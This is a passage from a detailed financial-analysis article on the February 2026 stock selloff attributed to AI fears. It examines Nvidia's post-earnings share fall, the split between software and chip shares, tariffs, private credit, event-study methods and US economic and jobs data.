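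Yardeni also said that AI might cause a recession if it kept destroying business models. Layoffs of office workers could lead to layoffs of manual workers, or losses in private credit could make loans hard to get, Edwards reported. Both are steps in Citrini's scenario.

The milder warnings from Citigroup and Goldman Sachs were concessions of the same kind. Citigroup's warning resembled Citrini's but did not include the 2028 deadline. Both banks described the risks even though they earn fees from trading and from helping companies raise money, which gives them a general interest in confident markets.

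Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei estimated that a 10% fall in share prices lasting through the second quarter of 2026 would by itself take about half a percentage point off US growth that year. At that rate, the S&P 500's 1.43% drop from its January record to the end of February would reduce growth by less than a tenth of a point.

Mei was more concerned about share prices falling while AI displaced workers without making companies much more productive. Flight's argument depends on AI lowering costs and raising real incomes. If companies cut staff because they expect AI to do the work, and AI then does it badly, workers lose their wages and the economy doesn't get the cheaper goods or higher profits that were supposed to make up for the loss.

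## Why Nvidia fell after record results

Tangermann called the fall in Nvidia's shares on February 26 "baffling" and attributed it to fear that spending on data centers could not last. Some analysts and fund managers agreed, but others blamed Nvidia's size, its use of its cash, its dependence on a few customers, or rival chips.

### The results and the share price

Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose 73% to $68.1 billion, beating the $65.9 billion analysts had expected, according to Krauskopf (2026). Data centers brought in 91% of the total. Gross margin rose to 75.0% from 73.4% in the previous quarter, even though a shortage was pushing up the price of memory chips. Net income nearly doubled to $43.0 billion, though about $5.5 billion of the pre-tax profit came from gains on Nvidia's stakes in other companies, such as Intel.

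Even the bottom of Nvidia's guidance range for the next quarter, $76.4 billion, was above the analysts' average forecast of $72.6 billion. The midpoint, $78.0 billion, implied that growth was still speeding up, to about 77% from a year earlier. The guidance left out sales of data center processors to China. Semafor's *Nvidia stock falls despite strong earnings* (2026) reports that Washington had approved sales of one older model there, but that Beijing had not clearly agreed.

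The shares had risen 0.9%, 0.7% and 1.4% on the first three days of the week. Most of the later prices in the table come from the running log in Kiplinger's *Nvidia Earnings* (2026).

| Time | Change from Wednesday's close |
|---|---|
| Wednesday, within ten minutes of the results | +3.5% |
| Start of the conference call | +2.5% |
| Half an hour into the call | +0.1% |
| End of the call | +0.7% |
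| Thursday, before the market opened | +0.8% |
| Thursday's close | −5.46% |
| Friday's close | about −9.4% |

Thursday's fall took about $260 billion off Nvidia's market value. Almost all of it came after the market opened, when investors had already had a night to study the figures and the earnings call. That makes the fall hard to link to any one thing the company said.

### How good results can lower a price

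A share price already reflects what investors expect, so good news raises it only if the news is better than expected. Much of Nvidia's good news was already known by February 25. Its biggest customers had announced their spending plans weeks earlier, and Nguyen noted in *Why Nvidia's stock is falling despite a historic earnings beat* that investors might therefore have expected strong results. The Associated Press wrote that such results had become so typical of Nvidia that they were losing their effect.

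Still, the guidance was 7.4% above the analysts' average and the share price fell 5.5%. Dividing Nvidia's market value by its expected sales for the next quarter shows how much less investors were willing to pay:

Before: $4.76 trillion ÷ $72.6 billion ≈ $65.6 for each dollar of sales

After: $4.50 trillion ÷ $78.0 billion ≈ $57.7 for each dollar of sales

That is a drop of about 12%. However, the calculation assumes that investors expected $72.6 billion, and they may have expected more. Nvidia often beat its own guidance, and *What AI bubble?* (Gerut, 2026) reported that the company had just done so by about $3 billion. An investor who knew this could add a few billion dollars to the published forecasts. Traders call this kind of unpublished expectation a "whisper number".

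If disappointment about the next quarter explained the whole fall, investors must have expected about $82.5 billion, since Nvidia's guidance of $78.0 billion is 5.46% less than that. That seems too high. Richard Clode, a portfolio manager at Janus Henderson, said the guidance was well above even the most optimistic hopes on the "buy side", the funds that own shares (*Nvidia’s AI boom tests investor patience as guidance questions grow*, Benefits and Pensions Monitor).

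Investors were more likely disappointed about 2027. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told clients that some on the buy side thought Nvidia could earn $12 or more per share that year, while the average published forecast was closer to $10. Analysts at J.P. Morgan linked the fall to uncertainty about data center growth in 2027, Reuters reported. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, said Wall Street really wanted to hear about demand in the following year and how long the boom would last. His remark is better evidence than most because he made it before the results, when he didn't know how the shares would react.

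Nvidia said little about that. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, expected sales to keep rising through 2026 and said shipments were scheduled into 2027, but she thought it was too early to estimate how much Rubin, the next generation of chips, would add late in the year. Tom Graff, chief investment officer at the advisory firm Facet, complained about the lack of detail.

A company's share price can fall without bad news if investors were hoping for good news that doesn't come. Suppose investors think there is an even chance that Nvidia will give a strong forecast for 2027 on its earnings call, and that a share would be worth $210 with the forecast and $180 without it. Before the call, they would pay about $195. If the call ends without the forecast, the price falls about 8%, to $180.

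Investors had been growing more cautious about Nvidia's long-term future for months. *Nvidia shares fall as investors fret over returns, look past strong results* (Singh, 2026) reports that the shares cost 24.5 times the next year's expected earnings, down from 34.6 times on October 29. The market value had fallen by about a tenth at most in that time, so expected earnings must have risen by more than a quarter. Investors expected higher profits in the next year but were paying less for profits in the years after it.

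### Doubts about Nvidia's customers

Most of the explanations analysts gave on Thursday concerned the companies that buy Nvidia's chips. Clode said the debate had moved from Nvidia's near-term results to whether capital spending on AI could last. Angelo Zino of the research firm CFRA wanted more signs that Nvidia's customers were making money from AI, though he rated the shares a "Strong Buy".

On the call, an analyst asked whether customers could keep increasing their spending. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, replied that he was "confident in their cash flow growing". Mike O'Rourke, chief market strategist at the brokerage JonesTrading, thought this was not fully candid, because free cash flow at Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google was "either collapsing or flattening". The two men may have meant different measures, since Amazon's operating cash flow grew in 2025 while its free cash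 flow shrank. O'Rourke's measure is more useful because it shows how much more a customer can spend on chips without borrowing.

Huang's main argument was that "compute is revenues". A cloud company short of capacity, as Microsoft and Alphabet were, can raise its sales by buying chips. But investors doubted that those sales would cover the cost.

The doubt was weeks old by then, and nothing in Nvidia's results made it worse. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley wrote that this was about the fifth time in three years that investors had worried about slowing growth. An old doubt can still explain a new fall, though, if investors had hoped that the results would settle it. Graff explained why they could not. If a company such as OpenAI was cutting back, he said, Nvidia's revenue would show it only one or two quarters later. (Two quarters later, Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion, up 106%.)

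In *Wall Street’s beef with Nvidia’s blowout earnings*, Oreskovic (2026) thought the fundamental problem was that more than half of Nvidia's revenue came from five hyperscalers, which would have to slow their spending at some point. The true share was about 46%, because the figure Nvidia reported, slightly over 50%, covered only its data center revenue. If the hyperscalers cut their orders by a fifth, Nvidia would lose roughly 9% of its sales.

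Nvidia's dependence on a few buyers is a weakness. Two direct customers accounted for 22% and 14% of its revenue for the year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Sales to other data center customers had recently grown faster than sales to hyperscalers, but some of that growth may still have depended on hyperscalers. Some of those other customers, such as CoreWeave, rent out computing, and Meta planned to use Nvidia's chips through such companies as well as in its own data centers. Concentration cannot explain why investors sold on that Thursday, but it makes Nvidia more vulnerable to any doubt about the hyperscalers.

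### Nvidia's own spending

Singh's report emphasized a different complaint, that Nvidia was investing its cash in other AI companies instead of returning it to shareholders. The results did contain new information about this.

| | First three quarters of the year | Latest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow | $61.7 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Returned through dividends and share buybacks | $37.0 billion | $4.1 billion |
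| Share of free cash flow returned | 60% | 12% |

In the latest quarter, Nvidia spent $12.8 billion on stakes in private companies. It paid another $13.0 billion in a deal with Groq, a chip company whose technology it licensed. When an analyst asked whether shareholders would get some of the roughly $100 billion in cash Nvidia might generate in 2026, Kress said the company wanted to keep investing in the AI industry.

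Shareholders could reasonably dislike this, but even if Nvidia had wasted all of that $25.8 billion, the loss would be only a tenth of the $260 billion fall in its market value. Such waste would explain the whole fall only if investors expected it to continue for years. Belton had also said before the results that investors were not questioning how Nvidia used its money.

Some of the money supports Nvidia's own customers, so this complaint partly repeats the worry about overinvestment. Nvidia announced an investment in Anthropic and was still negotiating one in OpenAI. It warned in its annual report that the OpenAI deal might never be completed.

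Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, pointed to a larger sum, the $95 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity that Nvidia had promised to buy. That was up from $16 billion a year earlier and, according to Gerut, $50.3 billion one quarter before. At the margin Nvidia forecast, $78 billion of quarterly revenue costs about $19.5 billion to produce, so the commitments equaled almost five quarters of such costs. Burry said that Nvidia had to place non-cancellable orders long before it knew what demand would be, and that the result could be "catastrophic" if enthusiasm for AI faded.

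Nvidia said it had secured the supplies to meet demand beyond the next several quarters, which is an advantage over competitors during a shortage. These supply commitments would become a burden only if customers cut back, so Burry's argument depends on whether the worry about overinvestment is right.

### Rival chips

Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm eMarketer, said competition was changing as Meta bought from AMD and the big cloud companies designed more of their own chips. Hardika Singh, an economic strategist at the research firm Fundstrat, wrote that Nvidia had failed to ease concerns about its "narrowing moat", or shrinking protection from competitors. She still thought Nvidia could win, and that emotion was driving the market more than logic.

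Share prices that week give this explanation little support. On Tuesday, AMD announced its deal with Meta, and a start-up called MatX announced that it had raised $500 million to build a chip meant to outperform Nvidia's, but Nvidia's shares rose 0.7%. On Thursday, when Nvidia was down 4.8%, AMD was down almost 3.7% and Broadcom, which helps cloud companies design their own chips, was down 6.5%, Oninvest reported. If investors had expected AMD and Broadcom to take Nvidia's customers soon, they should have been buying shares in both companies.

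The test is imperfect because the three shares often move together after Nvidia reports. A general fall in chip shares could have hidden a smaller shift in favor of AMD, which fell less than Nvidia. AMD's shares were also more expensive than Nvidia's relative to expected earnings, at 28.8 times. Paul Meeks, head of technology research at Freedom Capital Markets, found that absurd, since AMD's data center business was one-eleventh the size of Nvidia's and less profitable. The higher valuation may mean that investors expected Nvidia to lose ground over several years, but it doesn't show that they learned anything new about that on Thursday.

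Nvidia's results showed no sign that rivals were forcing it to cut prices or taking its sales. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research Partners, the only analyst with a "Sell" rating on Nvidia, had cited growing competition since December. Just before the results, he also predicted that limited manufacturing capacity would leave Nvidia little room to beat expectations, but it beat them easily.

### Software shares and profit-taking

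Thursday's trading also looked like a rotation from chip shares to software shares. Investors had an obvious reason to switch, since early in the week a fund of semiconductor shares was up more than 20% for the year while a software fund was down more than 27%. Jim Reid and his colleagues at Deutsche Bank told clients that the market had fallen mainly because semiconductor shares slumped, according to Edwards.

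But Thursday was the only day that week when software shares rose while Nvidia fell, and Salesforce's gain followed its own good results. Rotation from Nvidia into software shares probably added to Nvidia's fall, but it doesn't explain why investors switched.

Joshua Buchalter, an analyst at TD Cowen, thought the prices of software and AI hardware shares made little sense together. Software shares had fallen as if AI threatened the companies' existence, while shares in companies making the hardware AI would need were priced for a rapid drop in demand. But both prices could make sense if AI took software companies' customers and its builders had still bought too many chips. Different investors may also have been setting the two prices.

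Others may have sold to take profits. Adam Phillips of EP Wealth Advisors said the odds were against Nvidia because its shares had already risen so far. They were up nearly 43% in a year, but only about 4% in the four trading days before the results. Thursday's fall more than erased that four-day gain, so traders who had bought just before the results can account for only part of the selling.

Longer-term owners had more to protect. Charles Lewis Sizemore, an investment manager who writes for Kiplinger, had advised readers with a large part of their savings in Nvidia to consider selling some of it, however good the company was. Investors could do this without fearing AI. It is hard to say how many did so on Thursday, because the share price does not show who sold or why.

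Louis Navellier, who runs an investment firm, suggested that Nvidia's size was enough to explain the fall. Revenue grew 65%, or $85 billion, in the year to January. To keep growing at that rate, Nvidia would have to add $140 billion in the next year and $232 billion in the year after. Growth must slow eventually, even if every data center makes money. Navellier also mentioned questions about what would happen once customers finished their largest data centers, but he considered the lower share price a chance to buy.

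### How unusual the fall was

Nvidia's shares fell by an average of 3% after its last seven reports, according to Bespoke Investment Group, a research firm. Edwards quoted the figure on Friday morning, so it probably includes Thursday's fall. If so, the shares fell by an average of about 2.6% after the six earlier reports, and by roughly twice that on Thursday.

Nvidia's shares had fallen further a year earlier. They dropped more than 8% after the February 2025 report and 3.1% after the November 2025 report, according to the brokerage Schwab. They rose 3.2% after the May 2025 report.

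Nvidia's shares had begun falling after earnings reports well before the AI scare trade. They were lower 20 trading days after six of the seven reports from August 2024 to February 2026, according to E*TRADE's *Great (earnings) expectations* (2026). They had been higher after 60% of the previous 53 reports. At that rate, six or more falls in seven reports would happen by chance about 2% of the time. This figure makes the falls look somewhat more unusual than they were, because the brokerage chose the period after noticing them, and the war with Iran affected prices after the February report.

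The brokerage suggested that expectations had become too high. Nvidia's shares had risen about 918% between September 2022 and June 2024, and investors had come to expect it to beat forecasts by a wide margin every time. This explanation fits the long run of falls better than any worry that first appeared in February 2026.

### How much of the fall was fear of AI

If a fall of about 2.6% was normal after Nvidia's results, a little under half of Thursday's 5.46% fall needs no new explanation. This is only a rough guide, because the earlier falls varied widely and some may also have reflected doubts about AI spending.

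Those doubts are the most convincing explanation for the rest, because they account for why AMD and Broadcom also fell, why investors focused on 2027, and why they paid less for each dollar of expected sales. A cut in AI spending would hurt Nvidia more because it relies on hyperscalers, owns stakes in AI companies and has made supply commitments, so these exposures also fit the worry about overinvestment.

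High expectations, profit-taking and the difficulty of growing at Nvidia's size could all have lowered the share price without any fear of AI. So could competition from other chips, since a customer that switches to AMD is still spending on AI. Tangermann's reading was therefore reasonable as a partial explanation of Thursday's fall. Friday's further drop is weaker evidence for it, because tension with Iran and the inflation report were pulling down the rest of the market that day.

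## Which worry share prices reflected, and what else moved them

Nvidia's fall on Thursday was consistent with the worry about overinvestment, but Monday's selling had hit companies that AI might replace. In mid-February, Wittenstein and Vlastelica had called the two fears "increasingly at odds". Julia Wang, an investment chief at Nomura's wealth management business, told Bloomberg Television that they could not both be true at the same time.

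### How both worries could come true

In fact they could, if AI works well but competition keeps it cheap.

| Case | Companies that build AI | Companies AI might replace | Worry that comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disappoints | Lose money on data centers | Keep their customers | Overinvestment |
| AI succeeds and its builders keep the gains | Profit | Lose customers | Business disruption |
| AI succeeds, but competition passes the gains to users | Earn too little to repay the spending | Lose customers | Both |

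Suppose a company pays $100,000 a year for a software product, and AI could do the same job for $20,000 in electricity and other running costs. A lone AI supplier might charge $80,000, which would leave $60,000 a year to pay for its chips and buildings. If five suppliers offer equally good models, they will undercut one another until the price is perhaps $22,000. The customer then saves $78,000 a year, the old vendor loses $100,000 in revenue, and the winning AI supplier has only $2,000 to pay for its chips and buildings.

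Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculated how much revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need to justify the valuations at which investors bought their shares that spring, $852 billion and $965 billion. For investors to earn 15% a year, the companies would need combined annual revenue of about $1.68 trillion after ten years if they eventually keep 40 cents of each dollar of revenue as cash, or $2.79 trillion if competition leaves them with 25 cents. If investors accept 10% a year and the companies keep 40 cents, $733 billion would be enough. Peterson also pointed out that the profits from a productive technology may go to whoever owns the factories or distribution networks needed to sell what it makes.

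AI companies have taken value from each other in at least one recent case. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares the release of R1 in early 2025 with that of Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, in July 2026. Share indexes fell by similar amounts each time, but after Kimi K3 the sharpest losses were at other Chinese AI labs, not at US chip makers or model developers. The study suggests that competition from freely downloadable models moves profits around the industry instead of destroying them. Its evidence on share prices is descriptive, so other news may have caused part of the losses.

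### What each worry predicts for prices

If investors expect data center spending to stop, chip makers' shares should fall most, because chip makers would lose orders immediately. Hyperscalers would have wasted some money but would stop spending more, so the effect on their shares is more mixed. Software companies' shares should hold steady or even gain, because AI that disappoints would compete with them less.

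If investors are worried about business disruption, nearly the opposite should happen. Software shares should fall and chip shares should not, since AI that replaces software needs many chips. If investors are worried about jobs, the losses should extend to companies that lend to well-paid workers or sell them expensive things.

The table shows the changes in a large software fund, the PHLX index of semiconductor companies, and two sectors of the S&P 500. The figures come from Briefing.com's *Weekly Wrap* (2026), except Monday's figure for the semiconductor index, which was calculated from the other four days and the week's total and could be off by a few tenths of a point.

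| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fund | −4.7% | +1.9% | +3.1% | +2.2% | −1.3% | +1.0% |
| Chip index | −0.6% | +1.5% | +1.6% | −3.2% | −1.2% | −2.0% |
| Information technology | −1.1% | +1.2% | +1.8% | −1.8% | −2.2% | −2.2% |
| Financials | −3.3% | +0.5% | +1.7% | +1.3% | −2.0% | −2.0% |

### Monday and Thursday compared

Monday's share price moves fit the worry about business disruption. Software shares did about four percentage points worse than chip shares, and investingLive's *Market dynamics today* (2026) reported that chip shares were rising shortly after the market opened. The information technology sector's overall return hides this difference because the sector contains both groups. Microsoft, which fell 3.2%, is hard to classify because it sells software and is one of the biggest spenders on data centers.

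The falls in payments shares suggest that investors were also worried about jobs. In the Citrini memo, card companies lose fees to AI agents and also lose business because laid-off office workers spend less. *Payment stocks slide on disruption fears* (2026) reported that American Express was down 8.2% by midday, Mastercard 3.7% and Visa 2.9%, and attributed the selling to concern about white-collar jobs and spending on travel and luxuries. American Express depends on well-off customers and lends to them, while Visa and Mastercard only process payments. Capital One, another card lender, closed 8.8% lower. The lenders' larger falls fit worry about jobs better than worry about fees, although the gap narrowed in the afternoon. Parameter reported that American Express closed down 7.2% and Mastercard 5.7%.

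On Thursday the pattern reversed, and software stocks did more than five percentage points better than chip stocks. In *Software stocks bounce as Nvidia shares falter*, Ji called this one of the largest shifts from chip to software shares in recent history. AMD and Broadcom closed 3.4% and 3.2% lower, while two of Nvidia's big customers, Alphabet and Amazon, lost only 1.9% and 1.3%. Chipmakers would be expected to fall further than their customers if investors feared a cut in spending.

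Other shares that had fallen on Monday also rose on Thursday. *NVIDIA pullback weighs on market* (2026) lists gains of 7.0% at the travel company Expedia, which had lost 7.4% on Monday, and 4.9% at the credit data company Equifax, which had lost 4.6%. Financials, industrials, real estate and energy rose, and the equal-weighted S&P 500 gained 0.6%.

Changing views of how powerful AI is could explain both Monday and Thursday. Investors who come to think AI is more powerful than they expected have a reason to sell software shares and keep chip shares, as on Monday, and those who come to think it is less powerful have a reason to do the opposite, as on Thursday. If competition were going to pass the gains from AI to its users, shares in software companies and in the companies that build AI should fall together. That happened over the first half of February, when software companies and all four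 of the largest spenders lost value. Friday looked somewhat similar, with software and chip shares down by about the same amount, but several other things happened that day.

### Tariffs on Monday

AP (2026) put tariffs first in its account of Monday's fall. Trump had said on Saturday that he would raise his new worldwide tariff from 10% to 15%. On Monday morning he threatened further tariffs on countries that tried to reopen their trade deals, and the European Union was reportedly pausing approval of its deal.

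Tariffs hurt some companies. *AI-disruption fears send major averages lower* (2026) reported falls of 6.0% at the furniture seller Williams-Sonoma, 4.9% at Lululemon and 3.6% at Nike, all of which import much of what they sell. But software companies and card lenders import little, and they fell further than most. Tariffs could reduce card spending by raising prices, though one might then expect shops that sell everyday goods to suffer too. But shares in makers and sellers of such goods rose 1.5% as a group, and Walmart gained 2.3%. Five of the S&P 500's 11 sectors rose, according to Zacks' *Stock Market News for Feb 24, 2026* (2026).

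The timing also suggests that tariffs played a smaller part. At 6:13 a.m. on Monday, Edwards (2026) reported in *Stocks sell off as traders wake up* that S&P 500 futures, which trade while the stock market is closed, were down just 0.22%, and he blamed the tariffs. The index then opened almost unchanged and briefly rose before fears about AI hit software shares and spread to financial ones, according to Sosnick (2026) in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*. So the news of the 15% tariff, which was about two days old, seems to have done little damage by itself. The Citrini memo was also public before trading began, but a long Substack essay probably takes longer to reach investors than an announcement by the president. Monday morning's new threats may still have caused part of the later fall.

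### Inflation and private credit on Friday

Producer prices rose 0.5% in January and 0.8% excluding food and energy, compared with forecasts of 0.3% for both in Briefing.com's survey. Higher inflation can lower share prices by making the Federal Reserve less likely to cut interest rates, and the *Weekly Wrap* gives this as one reason financial shares fell.

Bond yields do little to support that explanation. The yield on two-year US government bonds depends heavily on what investors expect the Federal Reserve to do, so it should have risen if the inflation report had changed those expectations. Instead, it fell by 0.07 percentage points to 3.38%. Investors may have been buying government bonds for safety as tension with Iran grew, which could have hidden the effect of the report. However, a change in interest rates would usually cause broader selling of shares. Technology and financials fell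 by 2% or more, while the other nine sectors ended level or higher.

Private credit is a more convincing cause of the losses at financial companies. It had been a concern since the previous week, when Blue Owl limited withdrawals. On Monday, KKR fell 8.9% and Ares Management 7.0%. On Friday, the collapse of the British mortgage firm Market Financial Solutions added to the pressure, and Goldman Sachs fell 7.4%. The collapse had no obvious link to AI, but Block had announced its layoffs the evening before, and investors already feared for the software companies that private funds had lent to. Private credit and AI are therefore hard to separate as causes.

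The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, measured the connection better in *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026). The study compared publicly traded business development companies that had lent a lot to software firms with others that had lent little. Since October 2025, the first group's shares had done about five percentage points worse. General trouble in private credit should have hurt both groups, so the difference suggests that investors cared about software in particular.

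*AI disruption in private credit* (Avalos, Cornelli and Eren, 2026), a later study from the same institution, seems to contradict this. It found that investors were not valuing lenders with a lot of software loans any lower than other lenders. Less than 1% of the software loans were behind on payments, a smaller share than for other loans. But the study used a different measure, the price of each lender's shares relative to its dividends, and sorted lenders by how much they had lent to software firms in 2020. Its loan data stopped at the end of 2025, so they don't cover February. The two studies are compatible if investors began to treat the lenders differently only recently, and before any rise in missed payments.

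### Crowded positions

Some of the trading may have had little to do with opinions of AI. Suppose many funds own chip shares and have also sold borrowed software shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. To reduce their risk, they would have to sell chip shares and buy back software shares. If enough funds did so at once, they would produce Thursday's pattern even if every manager still believed that AI would destroy software companies.

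Price moves caused by forced trades tend to reverse once the trading ends, and software shares had recovered Monday's losses by Wednesday. But on Tuesday, Anthropic also announced partnerships with companies that investors had thought it would replace, including FactSet, whose shares rose 5.9%. Records of who held the shares and who sold them would be needed to tell whether the end of forced trading or the news explains the recovery, because daily prices cannot separate the two.

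Tariffs and interest rates tend to move most shares in the same direction, while news about AI, or funds reversing crowded bets, can push some up and others down. If one share rises 3% and another of equal weight falls 3%, an index of the two does not move. The BIS reported in March that the gap between the volatility of individual shares and that of the index had widened. This suggests that much of the movement came from something other than market-wide news such as tariffs and interest rates.

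### How an event study works

Researchers use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news changed a share price. They first use earlier months of prices to work out how the share usually moves with the market, and then subtract that usual movement from what happened on the day:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β (beta) is the share's sensitivity to the market. A share with a beta of 1.5 usually falls 1.5% when the market falls 1%. α (alpha) is the share's average return on a day when the market is flat, usually close to zero. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days, so it includes price moves from news that leaks early or spreads slowly.

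A simple version of the calculation compares KKR and Ares. Both manage private funds and lend to companies, but the Citrini memo named KKR and not Ares. The calculation assumes that each stock has an alpha of zero and a beta of 1.

| Monday, February 23 | Actual return | Expected from the S&P 500 | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| KKR (named) | −8.9% | −1.0% | −7.9% |
| Ares (not named) | −7.0% | −1.0% | −5.9% |

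Both companies' shares did much worse than the market can explain, and KKR did about 1.9 points worse than Ares. That difference is not a reliable estimate of the effect of Citrini's memo on KKR's share price. It would shrink to about 0.9 points if KKR's true beta were 2, and the two shares may differ by a point or two on many ordinary days.

Ares is also an imperfect comparison because the memo's argument applies to it too. Anyone persuaded that loans to software companies would go bad had good reason to sell both stocks. The 1.9 points can therefore measure only the effect of being named. The effect of the argument is part of the 5.9% that Ares lost, mixed with the effects of Blue Owl's troubles and everything else that hurt such companies that day.

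Being named in the story seems to have made little difference to software companies' share prices. Salesforce and ServiceNow, which it names, were down 5.3% and 4.3% at one point on Monday, according to Deep News' *Software and Payment Stocks Decline in U.S. Market*. Datadog closed 11.3% lower even though the story doesn't name it.

### Studies of AI news

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) includes a larger event study of the same week, centered on Anthropic's claims about Claude Code and COBOL. It covers 31 companies in three groups. Eight, including IBM and Accenture, sell services for old computer systems, and 16 are banks, insurers and payments companies that may depend on such systems. The other seven are software and cloud companies, and the study uses their average return in place of the market return.

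The study measured returns from February 23 to February 25. The service companies had a cumulative abnormal return of −6.4%, with a standard error of 1.4 points, and the financial companies −2.6%, with a standard error of 0.6. Without the first day, the figures were −0.9% and +0.3%. Nearly all of the fall therefore came on Monday, February 23, the day of the COBOL post but also the first trading day after the Citrini memo and the 15% tariff.

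IBM's 13% fall can explain at most 1.6 percentage points of the service companies' average fall, so investors were selling others in the group too. But worry about COBOL does not explain several of the results well. Companies whose financial filings mentioned COBOL, mainframes and similar terms more often did not clearly do worse. Banks also fell, though they should benefit if replacing their old systems gets cheaper. The Citrini memo or the tariffs could more easily explain the banks' fall.

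The study measures losses against software shares, which were also falling on Monday. This understates the other groups' losses and makes software's average loss zero by construction. The standard errors are probably too small, because shares in one industry tend to move together, so eight companies from it provide less evidence than eight unrelated companies would. The study describes its results as exploratory, which seems right.

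Studying many events reduces the risk that one day's unrelated news will distort the results. Nicola Borri and Yukun Liu helped create a weekly "AI Factor" from growth in worldwide AI use, as described in AlphaGalileo's *Analysis of 380 trillion AI tokens*. Companies whose shares tended to rise with AI use generally earned higher returns afterward. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) applies a measure of this kind to 29 releases of leading AI models. For each release, the paper ranks US companies by how closely their shares had followed AI use over the previous 13 weeks. In the days around the releases, the shares that had followed AI use most closely did better than those that had followed it least closely.

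Tariff news or an inflation report might coincide with one of those releases, but is unlikely to coincide with most of them. The result is therefore better evidence that AI news moves some shares relative to others. It does not show whether the sensitive companies gained or the rest lost, and an average over 29 releases cannot identify the cause of a fall on one Monday.

### What five days of prices can establish

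One week of prices can rule out some simple explanations. Fear of overinvestment cannot explain why software fell so much more than chips on Monday, and fear of business disruption cannot explain the reverse on Thursday. Tariffs alone would not have hit software companies and card lenders especially hard. Estimating how many points each cause contributed is much harder, because several arrived together and may have made one another worse. For example, a lender already short of cash is more exposed to bad news about software.

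Share prices also don't show whether investors were right, and which worry they seem to reflect can depend on the dates chosen. Software shares had fallen by almost 30% since October. From one Friday to the next, the software fund gained 1%, which recovered little of that loss, and the chip index lost 2%. That week alone might suggest that overinvestment had become the bigger worry.

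## Whether the economy was turning down and AI was cutting jobs

The US economy was growing slowly when Tangermann wrote that it was "lurching downward", and it has grown faster since. But employers had added very few jobs in 2025, and in the first 11 months of 2026 they blamed AI for about a fifth of the job cuts they announced.

### The economy as it looked in late February

The newest estimate of growth was a week old. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 1.4%, down from 4.4% in the quarter before. (An annual rate is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year. Output rose 0.4% in the quarter itself.) Bloomberg's *US GDP Grows 1.4%, Missing Forecasts on Shutdown, Trade* (2026) reported that the figure was below every forecast in a survey of economists.

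Much of the shortfall came from the partial federal government shutdown from October 1 to November 12. The bureau estimated that the lost work of federal employees took about one percentage point off growth. Consumer spending and private fixed investment, which exclude government and foreign trade, together grew 2.4%. The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model, which updates its growth estimate as data arrive, put growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 3.1%, investingLive (2026) reported, but it had overestimated growth in the previous quarter by 1.6 percentage points.

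Employers added 130,000 jobs in January and unemployment dipped to 4.3%, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Employment Situation* (2026). Economists had expected about 50,000 new jobs. However, health care and social services accounted for 124,000 of the 130,000, according to Haver Analytics' *January Employment Report* (2026), and hiring there depends little on the state of the economy.

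In the same release, the government cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, or just over 15,000 a month, according to Fox Business' *US economy added 130K jobs in January, delayed report shows*. Part of the weakness was in federal employment, which had shrunk by 324,000 since January 2025, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *January saw steady job growth* (2026). Other employers had therefore added roughly half a million jobs, which is still very few for a country with almost 160 million jobs.

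A pessimist in February could therefore have made a reasonable case from the official figures, because hiring had nearly stopped in 2025 and growth had just come in below every forecast.

### What the revisions changed

The government revises its growth estimates several times as better data come in. The latest figures in the table come from *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) and, for the first half of 2026, from *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, September 2026* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026), which lists other recent releases.

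| Quarter | First estimate of growth | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| January–March 2026 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| April–June 2026 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| July–September 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% |

The latest figures show that output barely grew at the end of 2025. But the government shutdown lowered growth in that quarter and raised it in the next, when federal employees were back at work. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026), published in June, shows government output rising at a 7.5% rate in the first quarter and private services at only 0.8%. Averaging the two quarters removes most of the distortion and shows the economy growing slowly, at a little under 1.4%.

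February's job figures, published after Tangermann's article, would have supported it better than any of the evidence in it. *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (Brown, 2026) reports that payrolls fell by 156,000 in February. The government's survey counts people on the payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, so the Citrini memo, Nvidia's results and the war with Iran came too late to have caused the drop. Employers then added 214,000 jobs in March, which more than made up for the loss.

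The weak hiring of 2025 was real, though. Each year the government checks its employer survey against state unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly all workers. For the year to March 2026, the preliminary check lowered the survey's job count by only 79,000, after reductions of 898,000 and 598,000 in the previous two years (Baker, 2026, *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers*).

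Hiring picked up in 2026, to an average of 71,000 jobs a month by November. That was still slow, but more than four times the 2025 pace, in a year when companies were using AI much more. GDP growth was probably slowing again by the end of the year. In late November, *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) cited an estimate of 2.9% for the fourth quarter.

### How jobs and unemployment could fall together

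In November, payrolls fell by 6,000, when economists had expected a rise of about 90,000. The government also lowered its estimate for September from 60,000 new jobs to 3,000. Yet unemployment fell to 4.0%, its lowest since January 2025.

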